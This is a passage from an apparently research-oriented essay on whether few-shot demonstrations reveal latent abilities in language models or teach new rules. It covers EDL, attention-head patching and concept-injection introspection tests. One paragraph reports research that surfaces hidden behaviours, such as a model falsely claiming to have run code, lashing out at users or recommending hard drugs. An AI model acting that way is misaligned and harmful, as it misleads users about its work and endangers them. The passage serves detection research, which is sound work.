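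The demonstration set is therefore the unit of replication. The simplest analysis calculates one score per set and compares those scores. Researchers who estimate uncertainty by resampling should resample whole sets. Reusing the same 50 questions after every set creates a similar dependence, because answers to the same question are related across sets. Social psychologists face this problem when they show the same words or pictures to many participants. Judd, Westfall and Kenny called it a "pervasive but largely ignored problem" in a 2012 paper that *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) cites.

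A test with very few sets can't support a firm conclusion, however many questions follow each set. One comparison by Bayat Makou and colleagues had 18 observations but only three independent draws of data, and they noted that a sign test on the draws could not give a p-value below 0.125. Four draws would lower that limit to 0.0625, and five to about 0.03. The four seeds that Wen and colleagues used are enough to establish a swing of 81 points but would be too few for a difference of five points. More sets would not have revealed the swing, because every set at a given checkpoint runs on the same weights.

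## Does needing only a few examples show that the ability was already there?

People often infer a latent mechanism when a model succeeds after only a few demonstrations. If six demonstrations seem far too few to teach the ability, they reason, the model must already have had it, and the demonstrations elicited it rather than taught it. This reasoning works for translation from French but fails for sums whose answers are all one too high. Whether the inference holds therefore depends on how much the examples would have had to teach, and on how quickly a model without the mechanism could have learned it.

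### Choosing among tasks learned in training

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known theoretical support for the inference. To predict text well, a model has to infer what kind of document the text comes from. Short biographies, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. If a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", a model can recognise the name-and-nationality pattern and write "Polish".

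Xie and colleagues call such a pattern a concept. The model's answer is an average over all the concepts it learned in training, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

Each demonstration shifts weight towards the concepts that predicted it well. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely concepts, and each demonstration is ten times as probable under the right concept as under any other. The probability of the right concept then rises from 0.1% to about 50% after three demonstrations and 99% after five.

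A few-shot prompt doesn't read like ordinary text, since no biography goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of document, that enough demonstrations still identify the right concept if each one reveals more about it than the abrupt transitions between demonstrations obscure. Small networks they trained on artificial documents of this kind learned from demonstrations.

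The proof assumes, however, that the concept behind the prompt is one of those in the training data. It explains why a few demonstrations can be enough when the ability is latent, but it doesn't cover the case where the ability is missing, so citing it as evidence that an ability was latent is circular.

The number of demonstrations a model needs also depends on which ones it gets. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, point out that Japan–Tokyo and France–Paris fit both "capital" and "largest city", while Australia–Sydney and Turkey–Istanbul fit only "largest city". In their test, which involved matching countries to sports, Qwen3-235B answered 20.2% of the questions correctly after eight demonstrations that several rules could explain, and 60.2% after eight that pointed clearly to one rule. A researcher who used only the ambiguous set might have concluded that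 the model was a slow learner or lacked the knowledge.

### Starting dispositions and S-curves

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the Bayesian account into a formula that they could fit to a model's behaviour. They asked a post-trained model, Llama-3.1-8B, whether it would say certain statements, after showing it up to 128 questions answered as, for instance, a psychopath or a moral nihilist would answer them. The log-odds that the model answers in character are:

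log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

N is the number of demonstrations, and b is the model's starting disposition, its log-odds with no demonstrations. γ is the weight of the demonstrations, and α, which is between 0 and 1, makes each new demonstration count for less than the one before. The last term is the effect of a steering vector towards the persona, where m is the vector's strength and a is the model's sensitivity to it.

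Converted to probabilities, this gives an S-curve, in which behaviour changes slowly as demonstrations accumulate, then suddenly, then levels off. Steering towards the persona shifts the curve left, so the model needs fewer demonstrations, and steering away from it shifts the curve right. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, which pushed the answers towards 50:50.

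Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that N^(1−α) = √N. The model then reaches 50% after 16 demonstrations, when √N = 4. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers this number to 4, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 36. Adding 2 by steering has the same effect as starting from b = −2, so a curve further to the left can be a sign that a model was already more disposed to the behaviour.

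But a model can also reach 50% early because it gives the demonstrations more weight:

| Model | No demonstrations | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = −4, γ = 1 | 2% | 5% | 12% | 50% |
| b = −2, γ = 1 | 12% | 27% | 50% | 88% |
| b = −4, γ = 2 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 98% |

The last two models both need four demonstrations to reach 50%. One was more disposed to the behaviour from the start, and the other learned faster from the prompt. A researcher who measures only how many demonstrations each model needs can't tell them apart. Their zero-shot probabilities would distinguish them, provided the models understand the question without demonstrations.

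A disposition is also different from an ability. Bigelow and colleagues chose behaviours that a capable model could produce but usually doesn't, and the formula assumes that a model can carry out the behaviour once it infers that this is the task. A low b may mean only that post-training has discouraged the behaviour. If the model can't do the task, its accuracy on balanced yes-or-no questions will stay near 50% however many demonstrations it gets.

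An S-curve does not prove that there is a latent mechanism either. In another experiment, the model had to label financial news with the sentiment labels swapped. It needed many more demonstrations than for the personas, but the formula still fitted well, with a correlation of 0.96. The swapped labels came from the prompt, so a partly new rule can produce the same kind of curve. The larger Llama-3.1-70B picked up the personas after only a few examples, so a number of examples that seems small for one model may be ordinary for another.

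### Measuring what the examples supplied

A more direct approach is to measure how much information a model takes from its examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, proposed a measure of this for fine-tuning. Before the model trains on each example, the researcher records its loss on the correct answer, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave that answer. A loss of 3 bits means a probability of one in eight, and a loss of 0.3 bits means about 81%. Excess description length, or EDL, is then:

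EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the average loss on new questions after training. The difference is the amount of information in the training answers that the model used to improve its predictions.

Suppose the losses on five examples are 3.0, 1.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 bits, and the final test loss is 0.3 bits. The losses add up to 5.0 bits. If every example had the final test loss, the total would be 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 bits, so the EDL is 3.5 bits. The first example contributes 2.7 bits of this, the second 0.7 and the third 0.1.

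Random labels give an EDL of zero. If a coin toss decides each yes-or-no answer, a model that assigns each answer a 50% probability has a loss of one bit on every example before training and one bit on every new question afterwards. Over five examples, the EDL is 5 − 5 = 0 bits. The model may memorise the training answers, but this doesn't help it predict new coin tosses.

This calculation assumes that the model initially gives each answer a probability of 50%, but a base model may give much of its probability to other words. Suppose it gives "yes" and "no" one-sixteenth each, so its first loss is 4 bits. If it then immediately learns that these are the only two answers, the EDL over five random labels is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 5 = 3 bits, all of which come from learning the label set.

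A low EDL is also ambiguous without the final loss, because EDL is zero both for a model that learned nothing and for one that predicted every answer perfectly from the start.

### How much one example can do

A single example can rule out many hypotheses about the task. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One solved example shows which kind of answer is wanted, and a model that can already add needs no further examples.

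Even a yes-or-no answer can narrow eight equally likely rules down to one. Suppose that for a certain input, one rule gives "yes" and the other seven give "no". If the answer is "yes", only the first rule is left. The model had given that answer a probability of one in eight, so its loss was 3 bits.

On average, though, a yes-or-no answer can't supply more than one bit. Here the answer would be "no" in seven cases out of eight, which eliminates a single rule and supplies 0.19 bits, so the average is 0.54 bits. Donoway and colleagues overstate their case when they write that a label can share more information with the rule, on average, than the label itself contains, because that is mathematically impossible.

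Six yes-or-no answers supply at most six bits on average, enough to pick one of 64 equally likely rules. No one could specify French in six bits, or in the few hundred bits that ten translated sentences might contain. If a model succeeds at something that complicated after so few examples, most of the ability must have come from training. But six answers could be enough to identify the right rule if the model only has to choose among 64 simple ones.

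A model can get information from the inputs in the examples as well as from the answers. Xie and colleagues found that longer examples improved in-context learning, partly because the inputs also reveal the concept. In the injection test, the six earlier trials contain six sets of activations, which may give the model much more information than the words "yes" and "no" do.

### The early spike from format

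Format is usually simple and quick to learn, so it makes EDL per example high at the start of training. Suppose that in the five-example case every answer begins with the words "The answer is", and that the losses on these words are 5.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 bits, with no loss on them in new questions. If the researcher scores these words too, they add 7.0 bits and raise the EDL from 3.5 to 10.5 bits. Two-thirds of the apparent learning comes from format, and the first example's contribution rises from 2.7 bits to 7.7.

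Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. This excludes the opening words, but the score still reflects what the model learns about which answers are allowed. A researcher could estimate that effect by repeating the measurement with random labels and subtracting the result.

The spike matters because Donoway and colleagues want to distinguish elicitation from teaching by how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. When training only elicits an ability, most of the improvement comes from the first examples and EDL per example falls steadily, but it can rise for a while when training teaches the ability.

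EDL per example can rise as the number of training examples grows. Suppose a task requires ten separate facts and each example contains one of them, chosen at random. It takes about 29 examples on average to see all ten. A model trained on only a few examples still does badly on new questions, so its final loss may be 2.8 bits, and an early loss of 3.0 bits adds just 0.2 bits to the EDL. If training continues until the model has learned enough to bring its final loss down to 0.3 bits, the same early loss adds 2.7 bits. Learning the format can hide this pattern, because those easy gains come first and make EDL per example fall before it rises.

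### What experiments with fine-tuning found

The experiments so far support the idea that elicitation takes much less information than teaching. *Bits That Count* (2026), an experimental companion to the theory, reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can often elicit a large share of its best performance. Teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. Donoway and colleagues also preview an experiment in which first teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication, reduced the information it needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100 and changed the curve from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. This is good evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference.

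*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. If the original scored 20% and the fully fine-tuned model 80%, recovering half the gap would mean a score of 50%. Recovering 95% of the gap required training thousands to tens of thousands of weights.

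One hundred 32-bit parameters can hold at most 400 bytes. That is far too little to store a skill such as reading comprehension, so the skill must have been in the other weights. But 400 bytes can hold a simple rule or an answer format. Training a few parameters also isn't the same as using a few examples, since a researcher can train 100 parameters on a very large dataset.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to look for behaviours that a model shows only in rare circumstances. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on blatant examples of each behaviour while updating only 5% of the weights in a small add-on to the model.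 For the false claims about code, this produced 64% of the effect of training the whole add-on, but it produced none of the effect for the other two behaviours.

Kane and colleagues told the behaviours apart by comparing them under identical conditions. No fixed learning speed marked a behaviour as hidden, because the model learned nothing with too few trainable weights and learned all three behaviours when all its weights were trainable. They have not yet established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

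Slow learning doesn't prove that an ability was missing. In another of their comparisons, Gemma 3 27B learned to express distress, which it already tends to do in long conversations, when 5% of the add-on was trainable, but it needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek. Gemma can write Greek, so it learned slowly because it had little tendency to use it when answering English questions.

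### From fine-tuning to prompts

Donoway and colleagues define EDL for supervised fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. A few-shot prompt doesn't change them, so applying EDL to prompts is an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one. A researcher would replace the loss before each training step with the loss on each demonstrated answer given the demonstrations before it, and replace the final test loss with the average loss on new questions after the full prompt. One run over the prompt gives all the losses on the demonstrated answers, so the calculation takes little compute.

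Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) show theoretically in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that training a model to predict the next item in a sequence minimises the same running sum of losses that EDL starts from. During a prompt, the model's activations hold what it has inferred from the examples so far, as the updated weights do in fine-tuning.

Several results about EDL may not hold for prompting. The proof that EDL is never negative on average assumes that no training step is expected to make predictions on new questions worse. An extra demonstration can easily make them worse, as when Liu gave every example the same label. The order of the demonstrations also changes the losses, so the researcher would have to average over many orders. The reported differences between elicitation and teaching all come from changes to the weights, so they don't justify applying those thresholds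 to a prompt. It is probably safest to compare EDL within one model, such as between the target rule and an equally difficult arbitrary rule.

Even a reliable EDL figure would not identify the mechanism. EDL measures how much predictions improved, and Donoway and colleagues say that pattern matching could produce the improvement.

### Simple new rules

A model can learn a simple rule from a few examples even if the rule is new to it. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that next-token training encourages this. The training loss counts predictions made after two examples as much as those made after 200, so a model does best if it settles early on a simple rule that fits them.

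Researchers trained small networks on thousands of artificial problems. In one set, each problem had its own randomly chosen linear formula, and the network had to predict outputs from a few solved cases. It did well on problems with formulas it had never encountered. Training had given it a latent, general method for fitting linear formulas, but the particular formula came from the prompt.

Some rules are short to state but hard to learn from a few examples. Elmoznino and colleagues also used a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which the examples are guesses at a hidden code of eight digits from 1 to 6, each with the number of digits it got right. Specifying the code takes only about 21 bits, but working it out from the guesses takes a lot of reasoning. Given a description of the game and some examples, GPT-4 predicted the results of new guesses worse than a baseline that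 used only how common each result had been. A much smaller network trained on Mastermind problems did far better. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may manage the task. Still, the result suggests that learning a rule from a few examples is better evidence of a latent mechanism when the rule is hard to work out from them, even if it is short.

### New tasks from known parts

A task can also be new even when all its parts are familiar. Suppose a model can carry out 20 operations, such as reversing or translating a word. Choosing one of them takes about 4.3 bits of information. There are 400 ways to apply two in a row, and choosing one of those takes about 8.6 bits. The examples need to supply only twice as much information to specify a combination the model may never have seen.

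The simplest Bayesian theory cannot explain how a model does a task that did not occur in training, because the task's starting probability is zero and no number of demonstrations can raise it. Tong and colleagues show how a model could still do the task by carrying out a series of steps it learned in training. The demonstrations then only need to identify each step. Errors accumulate across the steps, so a single unfamiliar step can spoil the result. An earlier paper, *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), likewise concludes that examples can get a model to do tasks seen in training, tasks similar to them, and tasks composed from them.

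The later paper's guarantee covers only tasks that someone has already divided into steps, with a separate prompt for each step. In one experiment, a small Llama model did seven-digit additions by following a fixed plan. Its performance was steadier when the plan used only operations it had practised, such as six-digit addition. When the plan included other seven-digit additions as steps, the model did worse than when it answered directly. A standard few-shot prompt shows only questions and final answers, so the model has to find the steps itself.

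If the base model in the injection test already detects injections and lacks only the link to its answers, the demonstrations only need to show which answer goes with which state. That is one bit of information, so a single trial could be enough. But a model without an existing signal might need only a few more bits to learn a rule about unusually large activations. The two models could learn at nearly the same speed, and six trials would be plenty for either.

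## Can the two be told apart inside the model?

Two models that need the same number of examples may still compute their answers differently. Researchers can look for the difference directly by finding the parts of a network that handle the demonstrations, then removing those parts or changing their output. They have learned a good deal this way about how models use examples, but have found it harder to establish whether a model had an ability before it was given any.

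### Attention heads, ablation and patching

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives every earlier token a weight, mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current token's activations. Gemma 2-2B, for example, has 26 layers with eight heads each, or 208 in all. The model predicts the next word from the last token's activations. Only attention heads move information between tokens, so any effect the demonstrations have on the answer must come through them.

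Ablation switches a head off, usually by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. If accuracy falls, the model was probably relying on that head. Activation patching copies a head's output from one run of the model into another. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, illustrate it with two prompts. The donor prompt is "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean →". The recipient is "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean →", where the examples no longer show a consistent relation. The researcher runs the recipient prompt with one head's output replaced by its average output on donor prompts, and measures the change in the probability of "Dirty":

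effect = P(Dirty | recipient, head patched) − P(Dirty | recipient)

A large effect means that the head carries something from the donor runs that helps to produce the right answer.

### Copying heads and task heads

Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. If A B appeared earlier and the current token is A, they raise the probability of B. They depend on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each token, which token came before it. In the prompt about "Clean", the last token is an arrow. The earlier arrows came just before "Cold" and "Small", so an induction head makes those two words more likely. Both are wrong here, although they are the right kind of word.

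Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, suggested that a looser version of this process, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning. They had causal evidence for small models but relied mainly on correlations for large ones. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, not by few-shot accuracy.

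Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, ranked heads by their patching effect across many tasks and kept the strongest (ten in GPT-J). They then averaged each head's output over few-shot prompts for one task and summed the averages to get that task's function vector. When they added the antonym vector to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples, the model tended to give the opposite of the word in the prompt.

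Across six tasks, such vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B, on questions the models could answer after ten demonstrations. The vectors worked in the early and middle layers but lost most of their effect in the late ones, so they seem to trigger a later computation rather than contain its result.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads by ablating each kind in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both measures, but heads that scored high on one usually scored fairly high on the other. They therefore spared the top heads of one kind when removing the other, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed function-vector heads. In models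 with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing randomly chosen heads.

Induction heads mattered more for the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, which explains much of the apparent conflict. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads behave like induction heads early in training and change later.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because researchers choose them by their effect on few-shot answers but choose induction heads by their attention patterns on repeated random text. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by choosing function-vector heads on one set of tasks and testing them on others. Their result seems to be convincing evidence that larger models do more than copy.

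Showing that a task depends on function-vector heads doesn't separate a latent mechanism from in-context rule learning, because both would depend on those heads. A function vector for antonyms presumably triggers knowledge from training. When the example sums in a prompt are all one too high, a function vector could carry the extra one, which the model learned from the prompt.

### Heads for recognising and learning tasks

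Pan and colleagues drew a distinction between task recognition and task learning that sounds closer to the question. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for heads that do each. They counted a head as a recognition head if its output pointed strongly towards the label words as a group, and as a learning head if it favoured the correct label over the others.

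On seven classification datasets, removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers in the label set from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top learning heads reduced that share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%. When the letters in the demonstration texts were shuffled, so that the demonstrations could teach no sensible rule, removing learning heads had little effect. Induction heads overlapped mainly with recognition heads.

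However, "recognition" in this work means identifying which labels are available, which is close to identifying the format, and "learning" can draw on what the model learned in training, as it can in Pan and colleagues' tests. The learning heads attended mostly to the test question and less to the demonstrated labels, as one might expect if they were using existing knowledge of sentiment. So if the learning heads are active in a few-shot run, that does not show that the model learned the rule from the demonstrations.

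### One rule, token by token

Arbitrary rules make the processing easier to follow because the model can't use the meanings of the words to find the answer. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) identified a circuit, a group of components that work together, for one such task in Llama 3 70B. A prompt could have three lines: "lamp ^ river ^ lamp", "stone ^ cloud ^ stone" and "glass ^ horse ^". The third word repeats the first, so the answer is "glass".

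At the second "lamp" and the second "stone", abstraction heads compare the word with the others on its line and mark it as a repeat of the line's first word. At the final "^", symbolic induction heads use these marks to predict that the next word will also repeat the first word on its line. Unlike ordinary induction heads, they work on the roles of the words rather than the words themselves. Retrieval heads, also at the final "^", then look up the first word of the current line, "glass", and raise its probability.

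Literal copying would fail here because the words that follow an earlier "^" are river, lamp, cloud, stone and horse, while "glass" follows a line break.

Wessel traced this circuit in three smaller models while varying the number of examples. On this rule, Gemma 2-2B got 17% of the answers right after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten. Largely the same heads contributed most at every count, and the contribution of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. The ranking was less stable in Qwen 3-4B. The circuit was detectable well before accuracy was high, but Wessel looked for it only in prompts that the model answered correctly. With one example, those were a minority of the prompts, and the measurement does not show that the circuit was also active in the failures.

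Patching gives stronger evidence. Wessel copied head outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with fewer. With one example in the recipient prompt, Gemma's accuracy rose from 17% to 88%. The accuracies below are for recipient prompts with no examples, where patching the same number of heads from outside the circuit had little effect:

| Model | No patch | Symbolic induction heads, donor with the same test words | Symbolic induction heads, donor with no shared words | Retrieval heads only | Both kinds of head |
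|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 1.0% | 31.0% | 23.0% | 17.5% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.5% | 35.5% | 38.5% | 48.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 0.0% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 15.5% | 44.0% |

A function vector did even better, raising Gemma's accuracy from 1% to 86%. With the retrieval heads switched off, accuracy with the same vector reached only 13%. Wessel concludes from these results that the machinery is already in the weights and that demonstrations supply its input.

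### What a patch brings with it

That conclusion seems right about the machinery, but it doesn't follow that the model had the rule before the demonstrations. An activation h(D) from a few-shot run depends on the demonstrations D in that run, so patching it into a run on the bare question q turns f(q; θ) into f(q, h(D); θ). The text of the demonstrations is gone, but the information in them can still determine the answer, so a rescue by patching can reproduce the original confound inside the network.

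Wessel's experiment shows this. The recipient prompt "glass ^ horse ^" is the same whether the third word should repeat the first or the second. The model tended to answer "glass" when the donor followed the first rule and "horse" when it followed the second. Gemma's accuracy was 56% on one rule and 72.5% on the other. A model that gave each prompt the same answer under both donors could score at most 100% on the two rules combined. These scores add up to 128.5%, so the donor must have determined the answer for more than a quarter of the prompts.

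The latent mechanism here was a general one for inferring such rules from examples and applying them to new words. The particular rule came from the donor's demonstrations, so it was not latent in the strong sense. In line with this reading, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that small transformers trained from scratch on this kind of task also develop abstraction heads, which they use to infer the rule from the example in the prompt.

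A theory of how patched vectors work supports the same conclusion. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang et al., 2025) proposes that a vector from a few-shot run acts like a single demonstration blended from the original ones. The paper derives this for a simplified transformer and predicts that one such vector will fail on certain one-to-one mappings that are too complex for a single demonstration, which is what happened in real language models. If the theory is even roughly right, patching in a task vector is closer to a one-shot test than to a zero-shot one.

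Patches can also carry over the answer format of the prompts they come from. Opiełka and colleagues extracted function vectors for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, and found the two almost unrelated. In one test, where the model had to continue "salty →", the antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in those prompts began with a bracket. Todd and colleagues had found that vectors work across 20 layouts, but those layouts differed only in details such as prefixes and separators.

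So if patching makes a base model succeed at a yes-or-no test, the donor may have supplied the format, the rule or both. The two-by-two table of prompts was meant to separate these same possibilities.

A patch may also put the network into a state it would never reach on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion that can arise when researchers replace only one direction in a component's activations, because this can switch on a pathway that is normally dormant. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case where patching one direction lowered the preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the whole component changed it by only 8%. It also mentions other researchers' reply that such effects can still be meaningful.

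Wessel replaced whole head outputs, which are less prone to this problem. The function vector is more prone to it, because Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to reach 86% accuracy. At its original strength, it raised accuracy only from 1% to 2%. Random vectors of the same size didn't help, so the effect was specific to the task, but it is better evidence of what the network can be made to do than of what it normally does.

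### Donors without shared words

When the donor and the recipient contain the same test words, the donor's retrieval heads may already carry the answer "glass". Wessel argues against this because retrieval heads alone raised Gemma's accuracy to only 17.5%, whereas a patch that only supplied the answer should have reached the 99% that Gemma scores with ten examples. This argument isn't fully convincing, because retrieval heads alone reached 48% in Llama 3.1-8B, and a patch of a few heads could supply the answer too weakly for the model to output it every time.

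A donor with no shared words rules out copying of the answer, since its activations can't contain a word that wasn't in its prompt. In Llama, such donors worked about as well as matched ones when Wessel patched only the symbolic induction heads, and in Gemma they kept most of the effect. These heads evidently carry an abstract rule, such as "repeat the first word", that other parts of the network can apply to new words. But the rule still comes from the demonstrations, so this control doesn't rule out in-context rule learning.

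### Donors that show only the format

Activations patched from a donor prompt can't carry a rule that was never in that prompt. For the injection test, the donor could be the format-only prompt, which contains six unrelated yes-or-no questions. The researcher would patch activations from this prompt into the bare question about injected concepts and measure discrimination.

The patch should be identical in injection and control trials. It may then make "yes" more likely in both, but any difference between them must come from the injection in the recipient. This precaution also helps with a few-shot donor but isn't sufficient, because the patch could still make the network answer "yes" when activations are unusually large. If a format-only donor produced good discrimination without making "yes" more likely on Lindsey's unrelated questions, that would be strong evidence of a latent mechanism.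 A failure would be weaker evidence against one, partly because the researcher might have patched the wrong heads.

Wessel did not try a donor of this kind. On the repeated-word task, it could never give high accuracy on both rules, because nothing in "glass ^ horse ^" indicates which word to repeat. A donor with equal numbers of examples of both rules could still be informative. If it made the model repeat one of the two words nearly every time, then much of the original rescue came from conveying the format, and the demonstrations only had to add which word to repeat.

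### Removing the copying heads

If a behaviour survives the loss of induction heads, literal copying by those heads can't be necessary for it. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations are evidence of this kind. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, discouraged copying during training. They trained two models with a billion weights each, and for one they left out of the training loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying from earlier in the text (31.7% of all tokens). That model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower.

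Şahin and colleagues then gave both models five-shot prompts for 34 tasks that normally require an answer from outside the prompt, such as naming capitals. The ordinary model scored 20.6% and the copy-suppressed model 19.5%. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the correct one often appeared in a demonstration. When they left out those demonstrations, the ordinary model's score fell to 15.1% and the copy-suppressed model's rose to 22.1%. Copying apparently accounted for part of the ordinary model's original score, although the drop may also reflect the false failures that Liu found when the correct label is missing from the prompt.

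This is good evidence that models can develop few-shot abilities without much copying, although the scores are low and the main results come from one training run of each model. More importantly, a model without copying heads may still infer a new rule from its examples, so removing those heads tests only for surface copying. A collapse after ablation would also be ambiguous, because induction heads overlap with the heads that recognise the label set, and removing the induction heads can make a capable model give unusable answers.

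### The same circuit with instructions alone

An instruction such as "Give the opposite of this word" contains no demonstrations. If it activates the same circuit as a few-shot prompt, the demonstrations in that prompt were not needed to supply the rule. Results from the two main studies of this question appear to conflict.

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from both instructions and demonstrations. The instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But of the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt, only seven were shared in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, and only four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. Davidson and colleagues note that they can't rule out a common representation. They left out some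 classification tasks where the instructions did not convey the answer format, so their results provide little evidence about the cases in which researchers most need a few-shot control.

A year later, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, defined the relevant heads differently and found much more overlap. They translated each head's output into the words it makes more likely, and looked for heads that promote words describing the task, such as "opposite" in antonym prompts. On average, instructions and demonstrations shared 73% of these heads in a post-trained Llama model. Patching the heads' activations into bare prompts like "Japan:" helped about equally whether the activations came from an instruction or from demonstrations. Activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency instead of its capital,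 did not help.

Both results could be correct, since a model may process instructions and demonstrations through partly different heads and still use shared ones to represent the task. The patching test is more persuasive than the overlap, because one head can do different things in different tasks. The patching test shows that a model can reach a working state for a familiar task without demonstrations.

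When it is unclear where a model's ability to do a task comes from, the main worry is how much of the rule the instruction reveals. "Repeat the first word" states the whole rule, while "Answer yes if a concept has been injected" names the task without describing what an injection does to activations. A model could follow the second instruction only if training had already linked those words to some internal signal. If it succeeded with this kind of instruction, using the same heads as in the few-shot run, that would be about the best internal evidence for a latent mechanism that these methods can offer.

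Base models are hard to test because they follow instructions poorly. Davidson and colleagues partly got around this by adding instruction vectors from post-trained models to their base versions, which substantially raised accuracy in three of the base models, but not in the Llama 3.2 ones. This suggests that the base models could already do simple word tasks. In the injection test, however, such a vector could also add something learned only in post-training.

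## Do examples show that a model can report its own internal states?

A language model can write convincingly about its own thoughts even when its words match nothing in its activations, because its training text is full of people describing theirs. Concept injection makes such reports checkable, because the experimenter knows which vector, if any, was added to the activations. Without demonstrations, some post-trained models have had real success on this test, while base models have failed it. These results leave open whether a few demonstrations would reveal the same ability in base models. Other studies of self-report used demonstrations, and at least two of their results have a simpler explanation.

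### What counts as detecting an injection

Lindsey started each injection just before the words "Trial 1" and continued it through the answer. A model steered towards "bread" tends to write about bread, and could then infer the injection from its own words. Lindsey therefore counted an answer only if the model reported an injection before it mentioned the concept.

Naming the injected concept is the less impressive half of the task, since a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. The vector has no obvious connection to the word "yes", but a model might still say yes because that lets it talk about bread. To check this, Lindsey changed the prompt so that Claude Opus 4.1 could name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials, about the same rate as before.

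The explanation in the prompt mattered more. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 answers suggested the model had noticed an injected concept. If a post-trained model depends this much on the prompt, a base model might too.

### Base models without demonstrations

A model can distinguish injection trials from control trials and still have a negative net score, so Lindsey's finding that no base model had a net score above zero doesn't show that base models can't tell them apart. The net score is the share of injection trials in which the model detects and correctly names the concept, minus the false-alarm rate. If a base model answers yes in 60% of injection trials and 30% of control trials, but detects and correctly names the concept in only 20% of injection trials, its net score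 is −10 points, even though its yes rate is 30 points higher in injection trials.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* measured discrimination directly and found it was about −3 points for the base version of Gemma 3 27B. However, the language model that graded the answers was instructed to count incoherent text as a no. Injections can make a model incoherent, so this rule could remove hits from the injection trials without removing false alarms from the control trials.

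The plain-text dialogue might also have put the base model at a disadvantage. The same paper tested several layouts on the post-trained Gemma. Without the usual chat formatting, or without any roles, the model detected fewer injections but still gave no false alarms, so plain text doesn't destroy the ability in a model that has it. But when the test was written as a conversation between Alice and Bob, or as a scene in a story, the model began to claim detections even though there was no injection.

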